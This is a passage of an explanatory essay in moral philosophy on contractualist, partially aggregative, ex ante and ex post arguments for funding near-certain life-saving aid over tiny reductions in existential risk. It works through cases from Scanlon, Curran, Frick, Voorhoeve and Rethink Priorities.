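# Contractualist and anti-aggregative objections to putting existential risk before saving lives

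## The choice between saving particular people and reducing a shared risk

Contractualist and anti-aggregative objections to existential risk reduction are arguments in moral philosophy about whether donors and governments should save a few people from likely death or very slightly reduce a danger to everyone. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Some philosophers and philanthropists put reducing such risks ahead of ordinary life-saving aid because, with billions of lives at stake, even a minute reduction saves more people on average. Critics can accept this calculation but deny that a great many small improvements in people's chances add up to a reason that outweighs the need of someone who is about to die.

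Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, sets out the choice through a philanthropist named Arthur. Arthur can pay for the treatment of ten patients, who will certainly die without it and almost certainly live with it. Or he can give the same money to research on the security of artificial intelligence. A country of one hundred million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe within their lifetimes, and his gift would halve that risk. To find the expected lives saved, Arthur multiplies the number of lives at stake by the change in the probability of losing them:

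100,000,000 × (1/1,000,000 − 1/2,000,000) = 50

A donor who goes by expected lives saved will fund the research, because it saves fifty lives in expectation and treating the patients saves ten. But if the catastrophe would kill either the whole country or nobody, the gift to research has a one-in-two-million chance of saving a hundred million people and otherwise saves no one. Arthur's gift would raise each inhabitant's chance of survival by one in two million if he funded the research, whereas treating the patients would make each of them almost certain to survive.

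Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, gives a version with larger numbers, in which one hundred Texans face certain death and eight million New Yorkers each face a one-in-ten-thousand chance of it. Protecting the New Yorkers would save eight hundred people in expectation. Nobody will ever face exactly this choice, as Francis remarks, but a government faces a similar one when it divides its budget between hospitals and preparation for an unlikely pandemic. So does a donor choosing between anti-malarial bednets and work against extinction. In that case, Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* defends the bednets on contractualist grounds (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes them).

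### The case against adding up claims

In this literature, a claim is one person's moral reason to receive help. Many authors call it a "complaint", and its strength depends on what that person stands to gain or lose. Arthur has to add claims across people to get from a hundred million tiny improvements to fifty lives. Many philosophers think such addition can lead to serious mistakes, and their favourite example comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the main statement of contractualism.

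In Scanlon's Transmitter Room, electrical equipment has fallen on the arm of Jones, who works at a television station. His hand is mashed and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. To free him, rescuers would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if they wait. Scanlon holds that they should free Jones at once, however many people are watching. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes the passage and objects, not very seriously, that common conviction may favour the football. Most philosophers who discuss the case agree with Scanlon. Yet if each viewer's annoyance counts for something, and if annoyances add up without limit, some audience is large enough that the rescuers ought to let Jones suffer until the match ends.

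In Curran's own variant, a bystander can stop a driverless train, which will make all its passengers somewhat late, or let it kill an unconscious man on the track. It seems wrong to let the man die, however many passengers would be delayed. Curran allows that, with enough passengers, running the man over might produce the better outcome, but holds that the bystander must still stop the train. In the same way, a critic of aggregation can accept that AI research would do more good than the ten treatments and still hold that Arthur ought to pay for the treatments.

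To explain why adding would be illegitimate, beyond the ugly answer it gives in these cases, philosophers usually appeal to what John Rawls called the separateness of persons. As Steuwer (2021) puts the complaint in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, utilitarians treat the benefits and burdens of many people as though a single entity enjoyed and suffered them all. Adding makes sense within one life, since the person who endures a painful operation is the person who later feels better. Across lives, it is less clear what the sum represents. If a million viewers each miss fifteen minutes of a match, nobody misses fifteen million minutes, whereas Jones suffers all of his pain himself.

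Frances Kamm offers another ground, respect for the person with the most at stake. On this view, telling the man on the track that his death is being considered alongside other people's timetables already fails to take his situation seriously. Curran notes that philosophers disagree about how much this respect requires. The bystander may have to not think about the trivial claims at all, or it may be enough that they are no part of the reason for leaving him there.

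Transmitter Room is an imperfect model of Arthur's problem. The viewers will certainly suffer something trivial, whereas the hundred million people in Curran's country will probably suffer nothing but face a small chance of a terrible loss. We therefore can't use intuitions about Transmitter Room to decide whether such a chance belongs with the trivial claims or the serious ones.

### Reasonable rejection

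Contractualism is Scanlon's attempt to explain such verdicts by a general account of wrongness. On this account, an act is wrong if someone affected could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Scanlon thinks people have good reason to want to live with others on terms they can justify to each of them, and that an act is therefore wrong because the agent cannot justify it to each person.

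The test restricts the reasons for rejecting a principle in two ways. First, the reasons must be personal, concerning what the principle would mean for somebody's own life, standing or claims. A person cannot reject a principle because the world would contain less happiness under it. Second, each person's reasons are considered separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, this bars people from objecting on behalf of a group, so many lesser complaints cannot outweigh one person's weightier one. Claims are therefore compared pairwise, one person's against one other person's, never against a sum. A viewer who objects to losing fifteen minutes of football has to compare that loss with what Jones will go through if the transmitter stays on, and a reasonable viewer then drops the objection. The same reasoning applies to every other viewer, however many there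 are.

The same restrictions cause trouble where numbers plainly seem to matter. Suppose a rescuer can reach either a rock with one stranger on it or a rock with two before the tide comes in. All three have the same thing to lose, so their claims are equal when compared in pairs, and neither of the two can count the other's death as their own loss. The rescuer might as well toss a coin, and some philosophers have accepted that result.

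In 1998 Scanlon offered what became known as the tie-breaker argument. If a rescuer can reach only one of two rocks, and one person is stranded on each, their claims balance. If one of the rocks holds a second person and the rescuer still treats the choice as even, that person can object that the rescuer is acting as if the second person were not there, and so is giving one human being's claim no weight. The first two claims already balance each other, so the additional claim breaks the tie, and the rescuer must save the two. Scanlon believed that this made numbers count without combining anyone's claims.

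Michael Otsuka objected that the extra person's complaint is not a personal reason that outweighs the lone stranger's, because each of the two, taken singly, has a claim only equal to the stranger's. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, accepts the objection and adds that it was a mistake to compare people strictly one against one. If morality consists of principles that take everyone's reasons into account, then the lone stranger must consider both people's reasons to live when deciding whether it is reasonable to reject a principle of saving the two. Several reasons can add up when they bear on one person's decision. Scanlon's example is a father who would like to stay late and work on a paper, but whose wife wants help with a project and whose daughter wants him to hear her practise. In the same way, one of the two lives balances the stranger's own, and the other makes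 it unreasonable for the stranger to reject the principle.

This revision changes how a contractualist must treat Jones's case. Scanlon now thinks the viewers' reasons do not add up because they are not relevant to the decision. The television company may have promised its viewers an uninterrupted match, but such a promise lapses when a man is in agony, so there are no obligations to add up. In Scanlon's view, relevance depends on the parties' relationship to one another as well as on how much each has to lose. He calls relevance "broadly speaking a moral question" and admits he has no general account of it.

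The change matters for Arthur because strict pairwise comparison gave contractualists the simplest argument for saving the ten patients. No inhabitant's one-in-two-million improvement can match a patient's near-certain death. Scanlon's revision removes that argument, and a contractualist who follows him must first decide whether so small a chance of survival is a relevant reason when compared with a patient's. Curran and Rethink Priorities both take the 1998 book as their reference point for contractualism, though neither relies entirely on strict pairwise comparison.

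### Three views about aggregation

The dispute about adding claims extends beyond contractualism, and two of the three main positions are full aggregation and non-aggregation. Full aggregation is the view that claims can always be added across people, so that enough small ones outweigh a large one. Utilitarians hold this view, and it normally supports Arthur's gift to AI research, though Francis points out that someone who adds up all claims but gives extra weight to people with worse prospects might still rescue the doomed Texans. Non-aggregation is the view that different people's claims may never be added together, so the agent should satisfy the strongest single claim.

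Non-aggregation gives the right answer about Jones, but in other cases it gives answers that few people can believe. Derek Parfit imagined a choice between sparing one person a hundred years of agony and sparing a million people a hundred years less a day of it. Pairwise comparison favours sparing the one person, because that person's agony would last a day longer than anyone else's.

Partial aggregation is the attempt to keep what is attractive on both sides: claims may be added, but only if each is strong enough to be relevant to the strongest competing claim. Mann (2026), who calls it the Relevance View, places it midway between the other two. Its best-known form is the Aggregate Relevant Claims rule from Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, which works in four steps:

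1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim, and the claim is stronger the more that person would gain from help and the worse off he or she would be without it.
2. Claims compete when the agent cannot satisfy them all.
3. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough next to the strongest claim that competes with it.
4. The agent should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, each weighted by its strength.

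Suppose a health service can either save one young adult from fatal appendicitis or protect some number of other people from paraplegia. Paraplegia is bad enough for claims to avoid it to count against a claim to be saved from death, so the service should prevent the paraplegias if there are enough of them. If the others would only be spared a mild headache, the third step excludes their claims, and the service should save the life even if it could instead prevent billions of headaches.

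Critics reply that the line between relevant and irrelevant claims seems drawn to get the desired answers. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, responds that a weaker claim is relevant if the person who has it, caring about his own interests as much as morality allows, could permissibly put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim. He may spend his own resources on preventing his paraplegia rather than on saving a stranger's life, but he may not do the same to prevent a headache. This test gives the line a rationale, but it depends on judgments about how selfish a person may be, which are hardly firmer than the judgments about paraplegia and headaches that the test is meant to support.

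In an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, 64 percent held that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that no number of headaches could. Another 31 percent would save the life in both cases, and 4 percent gave the fully aggregative answer that enough of either harm could outweigh a death. Voorhoeve warns that the sample probably overrepresents people already interested in the topic.

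### Claims when nobody knows the outcome

Voorhoeve's rule measures the strength of a person's claim by the harm they would suffer without help. Arthur does not know whether the people of the threatened country would suffer any harm, so he needs to know how risk affects a claim's strength before he can apply this or any other rule about competing claims.

Suppose that a lottery is about to kill exactly one of a million people, chosen at random, and that the only way to stop it will make a man named Bob lose his leg. On an ex ante view, the strength of a person's claim depends on how much the act changes that person's prospects before the outcome is known. Each of the million has only a weak claim, because each faces a one-in-a-million chance of death. Steuwer, who imagines forty million Californians under a giant roulette wheel, compares their risk to that of crossing the road or swimming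 in the ocean. Bob's claim is far stronger than anyone else's because he is certain to lose his leg if the lottery is stopped. A defender of the ex ante view who also limits aggregation will therefore let the lottery run.

On an ex post view, claims depend on the harm people would suffer in the possible outcomes, whoever they turn out to be. In the roulette case, someone is certain to die. Even though we don't know who that is, on this view they have a full-strength claim against death, which outweighs Bob's claim to keep his leg. Otsuka, who devised the case, would spare the unknown victim. Steuwer would spare Bob, arguing that before the wheel spins, no particular person is certain to be killed.

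Johann Frick, a leading defender of the ex ante view, contrasts cases in which "we know that someone will die" with cases in which "there is someone whom we know will die". In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) denies that this contrast matters morally as much as Frick claims. Rüger and other critics also worry that the ex ante view neglects statistical lives, which are lives that a group will predictably lose although nobody can say whose. Scanlon's 1998 book takes the ex post view, but Scanlon later moved away from it, crediting Frick's work.

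The lottery is an easy case for ex post views because a death is guaranteed. Steuwer replaces it with a separate gun aimed at each person. Each gun has a one-in-a-million chance of firing, so every individual's risk is the same as before, but the chance that at least one person dies is now only about 63 percent. Most ex post theorists give less weight to the claim of whoever would be worst off the more likely it is that there will be no victim. They would therefore discount heavily for the kind of catastrophe Arthur is worried about, which in all likelihood will never happen.

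### Longtermism and the standing of future people

Much of the support for reducing existential risk comes from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future often matter most in deciding what to do. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two of its main defenders, give what they consider a very conservative estimate of at least 100 trillion future people. If the calculation included numbers like that, Arthur's fifty expected lives would seem small.

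Some objections to longtermism don't depend on any view about aggregation. Some philosophers doubt that tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs should govern our choices. David Thorstad argues that reducing existential risk has far lower expected value than longtermists suppose. Others point to the non-identity problem. Our choices affect which people will ever exist, so it is hard to see how those who do come to exist could complain that we made them worse off.

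Curran relies on none of this. Curran assumes that people in the far future have claims on us just as the living do, and grants that work on their behalf may do vastly more good. The argument is against the claim that beneficence requires such work, and doesn't address any self-interested reasons living people may have for wanting it done. On these terms, a person born in ten thousand years counts for exactly as much as one of Arthur's patients. If that person's claim is weak, it is because Arthur can do so little to change how their life will go.

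## The ex ante contractualist case for aid over existential risk reduction

Contractualists who take the ex ante view measure people's claims by their prospects. They have a short argument for treating Arthur's ten patients, since each patient stands to gain far more from his money than anyone in the threatened country does. This argument is only as strong as the case for the ex ante view, which contractualists adopted for reasons unrelated to extinction.

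### Why contractualists look at prospects

Nearly everything people do puts someone else at some risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who benefits every day from the cars in his city, then dies when a blameless driver hits him. He would have been better off if driving had been banned, and his loss is far greater than the inconvenience a ban would have caused anyone. If he may object with hindsight, contractualists seem bound to forbid driving and every other useful activity that will eventually kill someone. Fried (2012) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that principles strict enough to exclude such trade-offs would rule out all action, and that any workable principles must let small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one.

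Contractualists can avoid this problem by considering each person's prospects. Before the accident, the man can expect to gain from a rule that permits driving, because its benefits to him are almost certain and the chance that it will kill him is tiny. A contractualist can therefore justify the rule to him personally, without weighing his death against other people's convenience.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, turns this thought into a general argument, which Rüger reconstructs with numbers. Suppose that a virus will kill a child named Ann unless a doctor treats her. One drug will certainly save her but will paralyse one of her legs. Another gives her a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, Ann's prospects are:

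- with the safe drug, 8
- with the risky drug, 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99

A doctor who cares only about Ann will give her the risky drug. Frick's example about mass vaccination puts a million children in Ann's position. The same reasoning applies to each of them, so a doctor who wants to do right by every child should use the risky drug, although about a thousand of them will die. Afterwards the doctor can tell any child's parents that this was the best choice for their child, given what anyone knew, which a doctor who chose the safe drug could not tell any parent. Rüger finds the argument "very seductive" but rejects it.

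Unlike the doctor, Arthur has no option that improves everybody's prospects, because the treatment is better for the patients and the research is better for everyone else. Frick has a separate argument for conflicts like this. A miner is stuck underground and will die unless the company mounts an expensive rescue. For the same money, the company could make the mine safer for the hundred people who will work there in future, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent and saving two lives in expectation. If only one future worker would benefit, the company should clearly save the trapped miner from certain death rather than lower that worker's risk by two percentage points. None of the other ninety-nine workers has a stronger claim than the first, so a company that compares claims in pairs should still mount the rescue.

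Health planners face a similar choice when they divide a fixed budget between drugs for people who already have AIDS and cheaper measures that would prevent more deaths. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued that, because all lives have equal worth, planners have no sound moral basis for favouring identified patients. Frick disputes this in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) finds that the ex ante view fits many of our intuitions about cases where saving the greater number conflicts with saving those most at risk. He doubts that it can fit all of them.

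Rüger's main objection is that the view makes the right choice depend too much on what people know. In his example, a villain has put twenty-six hostages in separate glass boxes. He will shoot either at the one weak box, killing whoever is inside, or at the other twenty-five, whose heavy glass will stop the bullets but shatter, disfiguring the people inside for life and leaving them at 9.5 on the scale from 0 to 10. A bystander has to choose for him. If everybody can see that a woman named Zeta is in the weak box, a contractualist will spare her, since nobody else stands to lose nearly as much. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 25-in-26 chance of escaping unhurt if the villain fires at the weak box. This gives each of them an expected value of 9.62, compared with 9.52 if he fires at the others, so on Frick's view the bystander should let him kill whoever is in the weak box.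 Rüger sees no reason why opaque glass should make this difference, and objects that the number of people facing a minor injury now determines whether somebody dies.

Steuwer seems to avoid the result by discounting claims for objective risk rather than for our ignorance. Whoever is in the weak box will certainly die if the villain fires at it, even if nobody knows who that is.

### From the transmitter room to malaria nets

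Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author wrote *If contractualism, then AMF* in 2023 for the think tank Rethink Priorities. They consider the ex ante view the most plausible form of contractualism and use it in a three-step argument for funding bednets.

The argument begins with harms that will certainly happen without help and certainly won't happen with it. Contractualists agree that rescuers should free Jones, the injured technician in Scanlon's example, even though the viewers lose part of their broadcast. Freeing him takes something away from the viewers, and harming people is usually harder to justify than not helping them. So if it is right to free Jones, it should be at least as easy to justify preventing one grave harm rather than a great many tiny ones when the rescuer takes nothing away from anyone.

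On this view, the number of people can still matter. Suppose a rescuer can save either Nora from death or one or more other people from paraplegia. If there is only one other person, the rescuer should save Nora. If there are two, Scanlon's tie-breaker argument suggests that the additional person can object if their presence makes no difference to what the rescuer does. Perhaps the rescuer should now hold a lottery weighted heavily towards Nora. Each further person strengthens the case for the group, until the rescuer should simply save them. Papercuts never count, because they are too trivial compared with a death. Scanlon no longer defends the tie-breaker argument, so it is a weak basis for counting numbers, but the case for bednets does not depend on it.

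Next, Rethink Priorities extends the reasoning from large and small harms to large and small probabilities of the same harm. Amy has a 0.5 chance of dying within the hour, and two hundred other people have a 0.01 chance each. Death would be equally bad for all of them. A rescuer can remove Amy's risk or everyone else's, but not both. The expected lives saved are:

- for Amy, 1 × 0.5 = 0.5
- for the others, 200 × 0.01 = 2

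Helping the two hundred saves four times as many lives in expectation. On the ex ante view, however, Amy's claim is fifty times as strong as anyone else's. The suggestion is that a 0.01 chance of death compares with a 0.5 chance roughly as a few minutes of watching football compare with Jones's electric shocks. Amy's claim therefore "probably" outweighs all the others.

The hedge is wise, because a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying within the hour is far more serious than missing part of a match. If the two hundred risks are independent, the chance that at least one of these people will die without help is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent, so a death among them is more likely than Amy's. Fischer and the co-author also don't think that a larger risk always outweighs any number of smaller ones. They allow that a rescuer might have to help a thousand people who each have a 0.49 chance of death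 rather than one person with a 0.5 chance. They don't say where between 0.49 and 0.01 the weaker claims stop counting.

The remaining step is to compare the two causes. A donation to the Against Malaria Foundation lowers some people's chances of dying of malaria. A donation to prevent an asteroid strike lowers everybody's chances of dying in one, but by much less per person. The two deaths are about equally bad for the person who dies, so whoever gets the larger reduction in risk has the stronger claim. Each net recipient's gain may be fairly small, because nets also go to children who might have survived without them. The argument requires only that this gain be much larger than anyone's gain from work on extinction.

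For the second half of that comparison, they use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates that the risk of extinction is one in a million from an asteroid and one in thirty from the worst human-made threat other than AI. They then assume that an effort to reduce such a risk might cut it by one ten-thousandth. Each living person would then gain a one-in-ten-billion chance of being saved by the work on asteroids and a one-in-300,000 chance of being saved by the work on the larger threat. Any particular person not yet born would gain even less, because that person is so unlikely ever to exist.

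The strength of a claim depends on how bad a harm is as well as how likely it is, so a small chance of something much worse than death might outweigh a larger chance of death. This could favour work on "s-risks", risks of suffering on an enormous scale, for instance at the hands of a malicious AI. Rethink Priorities grants that if a donor could cut one person's chance of fifty years' torture followed by death from 0.0002 to 0.0001, that person might have a stronger claim than someone whose chance of dying now the donor could cut from 0.2 to 0.1. It replies that these fates require a series of unlikely events, and that contractualists may be entitled to ignore a sufficiently small probability, since they want to know what people could reasonably accept and are not trying to satisfy the axioms of a decision theory. Ignoring such probabilities does avoid the strange result that someone else's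 minute chance of torture comes before a child with malaria. But if a much worse harm can make up for a thousandfold lower probability, contractualists need to explain why it can't make up for a millionfold lower one.

### Arthur's gift, one person at a time

To assess Arthur's choice ex ante, Curran identifies the people affected in a way that doesn't depend on what happens to them, for example by numbering the inhabitants of the threatened country from one to one hundred million. Each inhabitant's claim to the research is worth a one-in-two-million chance of a life. Arthur's patients have exhausted all other treatments, so each patient's claim is worth nearly a whole life, about two million times as much. Anyone who accepts non-aggregation must conclude that Arthur is obliged to pay for the treatment rather than fund the research.

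In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran describes a parallel case in which the totals are much further apart. A hundred million people each have a 0.005 percent risk of developing a fatal disease, which a cheap pill would eliminate. One man already has the disease, and an expensive treatment would almost certainly cure him, but there is not enough money for both. The pill would save five thousand lives in expectation, yet an ex ante contractualist who compares claims in pairs will treat the man.

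| Case | Claim of each person among the few | Claim of each person among the many | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy or the two hundred | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 or 2 |
| Arthur's patients or AI research | nearly 1 | 0.0000005 | 10 or 50 |
| One sick man or the pill | nearly 1 | 0.00005 | 1 or 5,000 |

These verdicts don't depend on the size of the larger group. Arthur would have to pay for the treatment even if the threatened country had a hundred billion inhabitants. But suppose a thousand people were going to work in the mine instead of a hundred, so that the safety measures would save twenty lives in expectation. Frick says that a view requiring the company to rescue the one trapped miner even then "goes too far". The proposed remedy is to supplement contractualism with other principles, such as one that gives weight to how many lives will be lost overall. Rüger considers this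 ad hoc, because any theory looks good if its defenders can borrow from utilitarianism whenever it gives the wrong answer.

Frick's concession matters more to a donor than the tidiness of the resulting theory. If twenty expected lives can outweigh one miner's certain death, five thousand can presumably outweigh one sick man's death, and it is at least an open question whether fifty can outweigh ten in Arthur's case. Frick might reply that a large mine is almost certain to have fatal accidents, whereas the AI catastrophe will probably never happen. But that is a difference in outcomes, and on the ex ante view claims depend only on each person's prospects.

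The verdict also depends on when Arthur assesses people's claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a contractualist who wants to justify a rule to someone in advance has to decide how far in advance. Suppose that Arthur's ten patients come from the threatened country. Before anyone fell ill, each inhabitant had a one-in-ten-million chance of becoming one of the ten, and would have gained five times as much protection from the research as from the treatment. At that time, a policy of funding the research would have improved everyone's prospects, and the argument about Ann would have supported it. Once the ten fall ill, the same way of measuring claims supports the treatment. Defenders of bednets have less reason to worry about this than Arthur does, because children in some regions bear the risk of malaria from birth, while most people elsewhere never do.

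### Can a tiny risk be relevant?

Partial aggregation would favour the research if a one-in-two-million chance of survival were a relevant claim. Arthur could then add up a hundred million of these claims, and the research would win by fifty expected lives to ten. Curran argues that such claims are not relevant, based on the reasons people distrust aggregation in the first place. Nobody will ever experience the sum of a hundred million small changes in prospects, just as nobody misses fifteen million minutes of football. It also seems disrespectful to a dying patient to weigh such slight chances against the loss of a life.

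The point about sums is less convincing for risks than it is for football. Rüger observes that when many people work in an unsafe mine, their small risks make it more likely that somebody will die, and that person will suffer the whole loss. Curran agrees that risks can add up in this way from an ex post perspective, and argues only that they don't once we "divorce" people's risks from the outcomes. But surely we care about a person's prospects because one of those outcomes will come about. An ex ante theorist who is willing to aggregate at all could reasonably refuse to separate the risks from the outcomes.

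Curran's other argument builds on Voorhoeve's idea that a weaker claim is relevant if the person who has it may put it ahead of a stranger's stronger one. Voorhoeve compared harms of different sizes, and Curran extends the idea to risks with a "sacrifice test". One person's claim to avoid a harm is relevant to another person's claim only if the first person would be permitted to refuse to bear that harm in order to spare the second person theirs. As on Voorhoeve's account, a claim to avoid paraplegia passes the test when a stranger's life is at stake, but a claim to avoid a headache does not.

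To apply the test to risk, Curran imagines that Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across the road. Nobody else is around, and without help the child is likely, though not certain, to suffocate. The road is fairly dangerous and visibility is poor, so although Harry can't see any traffic, there is a very small chance that a vehicle will kill him as he crosses. Curran expects most people to agree that it would be wrong for Harry not to help. If so, a claim to avoid a tiny risk of death is not relevant to a claim to avoid a large one, and the hundred million claims in Arthur's case should be disregarded, just as claims to avoid headaches would be.

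Harry certainly ought to cross. People take the same risk to buy milk, and anyone who does can hardly refuse to take it to save a child's life. But a utilitarian would agree, because one large risk outweighs one tiny one. So the example alone can't show that tiny risks never add up. That conclusion depends on the sacrifice test, which takes a judgment about what one person must do alone and applies it to cases involving millions.

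Suppose that the child will live only if ten million people each run across such a road, with a one-in-two-million chance of being killed. This matches Arthur's choice, which has ten million inhabitants for every patient. If only one person had to run, it would be wrong for them to refuse. Yet if the ten million runners' risks are independent, about five of them will die to save one child, and it is hard to believe that anyone ought to organise the run. A person can therefore accept Curran's judgment about Harry and still reject the test. Curran might reply that Arthur's case is different because an AI catastrophe would strike everyone or no one, so probably nobody would die. But again, an ex ante theorist cannot appeal to this, since each runner's prospects are the same whether the risks are independent or shared.

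Curran also acknowledges in a footnote that some people respond differently if the rescuer has to enter a low-risk "death lottery" instead of crossing a road. Curran may not share their intuitions, and would in any case give more weight to how people handle risk in everyday life, especially when a theory is meant to guide practice. That is generally sensible, but Arthur is choosing between probabilities that an adviser has given him, which looks more like entering the lottery than crossing the road.

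It would be better to say that a person could reasonably refuse a one-in-a-hundred chance of death for a stranger's sake, but not a one-in-two-million chance. This defends the verdict about Arthur but undermines the verdict about Amy. If a bystander may refuse a 0.01 risk of death that would free a stranger from a 0.5 risk, then on Voorhoeve's account each of the two hundred has a relevant claim. Someone who accepts partial aggregation will add those claims together, get 2 against 0.5, and help the two hundred. By the same reasoning, AI research that cut everybody's risk by one percentage point would create relevant claims, and Rethink Priorities concedes that a large enough reduction in a high enough AI risk would beat aid.

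### What a contractualist donor would maximise

Effective altruists, who try to give where it does the most good, usually compare causes by expected value. Rethink Priorities proposes that a contractualist donor should instead maximise something like "the relevant strength-weighted moral claims that are addressed per dollar spent". For each option, the donor sets aside claims too weak to be relevant, weights each remaining claim mainly by how much its holder can expect to gain, and adds up the results.

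For Arthur, the treatment scores about 10. The research scores 0, because none of the hundred million claims is relevant. If they were relevant, the research would score 50, the number of lives it saves in expectation. So the contractualist donor and the donor who goes by expected lives saved use the same arithmetic here and disagree only about which claims to leave out.

Numbers still matter when claims are about equally strong. Many very poor people are in roughly the same position, and a donor who can help one more of them at no extra cost should do so, because the donor couldn't justify leaving that person out. A contractualist therefore has reason to care about cost-effectiveness and to prefer a charity that protects more children for the same money. The contractualist argument for aid most clearly supports charities like those that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, ranks highest, because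 their help is very likely to make a large difference to somebody. It doesn't show that all work on global poverty comes before reducing existential risk, since some projects for the poor are unlikely to succeed and so lack this advantage.

Rethink Priorities argues that contractualists' concern with what people can justify to one another doesn't mean they should put claims of justice first. A man who has maliciously broken a woman's window owes her a repair, but he should save a stranger from a slow and agonising death instead if he can't do both. Reparations for slavery rest on much more serious claims, but it isn't clear that any living recipient's claim is stronger than that of a child who will die of malaria without help. The same goes for any special claim that fellow citizens have on a donor. The claims of homeless people in a rich donor's own country might be weaker than that child's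 but still stronger than those of everyone whom work on extinction would very slightly protect.

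## Why ex post and partly aggregative views can reach the same verdict

Ex ante theorists side with Arthur's patients because nobody in the threatened country has much to gain from the research. Ex post theorists count the deaths that could follow from each choice, whoever the victims turn out to be, so they may seem better able to limit aggregation and still put prevention first.

*Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (Curran 2022), which gives an earlier version of the argument about Arthur, illustrates the difference with five doses of a medicine. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five doses to survive. Exactly one of five other people will develop the same disease without treatment, and giving each of them one dose would protect them all. Ex ante, Bernard's claim is worth nearly a whole life, and each of the others' claims is worth a fifth of one. Ex post, the claims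 are equal, because one person will die no matter who gets the doses.

### When the risks are independent

Suppose that each of the hundred million inhabitants of Arthur's country faces a separate one-in-a-million risk of death, and that the research would halve every one of these risks. The expected deaths are:

- if Arthur pays for the treatment, 100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 100 inhabitants
- if he funds the research, 100,000,000 × 1/2,000,000 = 50 inhabitants, plus the 10 patients

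Funding the research means forty fewer deaths. With so many separate risks, the number of deaths will almost certainly be close to the expected number, so about fifty more inhabitants will die if Arthur treats his patients.

Ex post theorists can turn this forecast into individual claims using a method that Steuwer suggests. They rank the inhabitants from worst off to best off in each possible outcome, then ask how likely the person in each place is to die. The person in seventy-fifth place, for example, has a more than 99 percent chance of dying without the research and a less than 0.1 percent chance with it. Whoever that turns out to be has a claim of almost full strength. The person in first place will die either way, and the person in two-hundredth place will live either way. Curran simplifies this to fifty claims against death. A partial aggregationist will weigh these against the patients'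 ten claims and fund the research.

### Why ex post theorists discount claims

A catastrophe that probably won't happen is harder for ex post theorists to handle. Otsuka proposes in *Risking Life and Limb* that they discount the claim of whoever would suffer a harm by how unlikely it is that anyone will suffer it.

A new flight path over a remote island with one inhabitant shows why contractualists need to discount. The route would save many passengers time, but there is a tiny chance that a plane will fall on the islander. If the islander had a full-strength claim against death, no amount of convenience could outweigh it, and contractualists would have to forbid the route, just as they seemed bound to forbid driving. Discounting weakens the islander's claim enough for the passengers' convenience to match it.

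Ex post theorists could instead recognise full-strength claims when somebody is certain to suffer, and no claims otherwise. Steuwer objects that this makes too much depend on remote possibilities. Suppose a coin toss will benefit one person and harm another, so somebody is certain to lose. If we then allow for the slight chance that the coin lands on its edge and harms nobody, it makes more sense to reduce the loser's claim very slightly than to eliminate it.

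### When everyone lives or dies together

In Curran's original case the inhabitants face a dependent risk, one that strikes everyone together or no one, so there is no possible outcome in which fifty or a hundred of them die. Curran therefore considers a hundred million claims against death and discounts each according to how much difference the research makes:

1. The research lowers the probability of the catastrophe from 0.0001 percent to 0.00005 percent, a difference of 0.00005 percentage points.
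2. The discount on each claim is 100 − 0.00005 = 99.99995 percent.
3. Each claim is then worth 0.0000005 of a life.

Each claim had this same strength ex ante. Ranking the inhabitants from worst off to best off makes no difference, because they all share the same fate. Steuwer makes the same point about a gas that has a one-in-forty-million chance of turning toxic over California and killing all forty million people there. The expected number of deaths is one, as it is when a roulette wheel picks a single victim, but nobody's claim against releasing the gas is stronger ex post than ex ante. So an ex post theorist who compares claims in pairs will also tell Arthur to treat the patients.

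The claims would be just as weak if the country faced a 10 percent risk and the research lowered it by the same 0.00005 percentage points. Curran expects most attempts to influence the far future to make only tiny differences like this, because we have little control over it. Leaving money in trust might be an exception. Curran also allows that people who face a large risk may deserve some priority because they can expect to be badly off, which would strengthen their claims somewhat.

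### What Arthur can tell the patients

A partial aggregationist might still want to add up the discounted claims, which would again come to fifty lives against ten. Curran replies that these discounted claims are not relevant to the patients' claims, and considers how Arthur could justify himself to the ten people he leaves to die.

If the risks are independent, Arthur can tell the patients that saving them would mean letting about fifty other people die. This may not console them, but he has compared their lives with other lives that are really at stake. If the risk is dependent, he can't tell them this, because he is almost certain that he could save all ten without anyone else dying as a result. Curran argues that letting them die anyway seems disrespectful, and the ex ante arguments about sums that nobody experiences and about the sacrifice test apply here too.

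Arthur can still give the patients a reason, which is that treating them has a one in two million chance of leading to a hundred million deaths. The two sides disagree about whether the number of deaths in that outcome matters, and so about whether his reason is good enough.

Whether Arthur expects other people to die also can't be essential. Suppose the research had a 40 percent chance of saving the whole country. Arthur still couldn't tell the patients that other people would probably die if he treated them, but it would be absurd for him to ignore the country for that reason. Each inhabitant would now have a claim worth 0.4 of a life, which is surely relevant to a patient's claim. So Curran's conclusion must rest on how weak the discounted claims are, and only indirectly on what Arthur expects to happen.

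### Discounting before or after judging relevance

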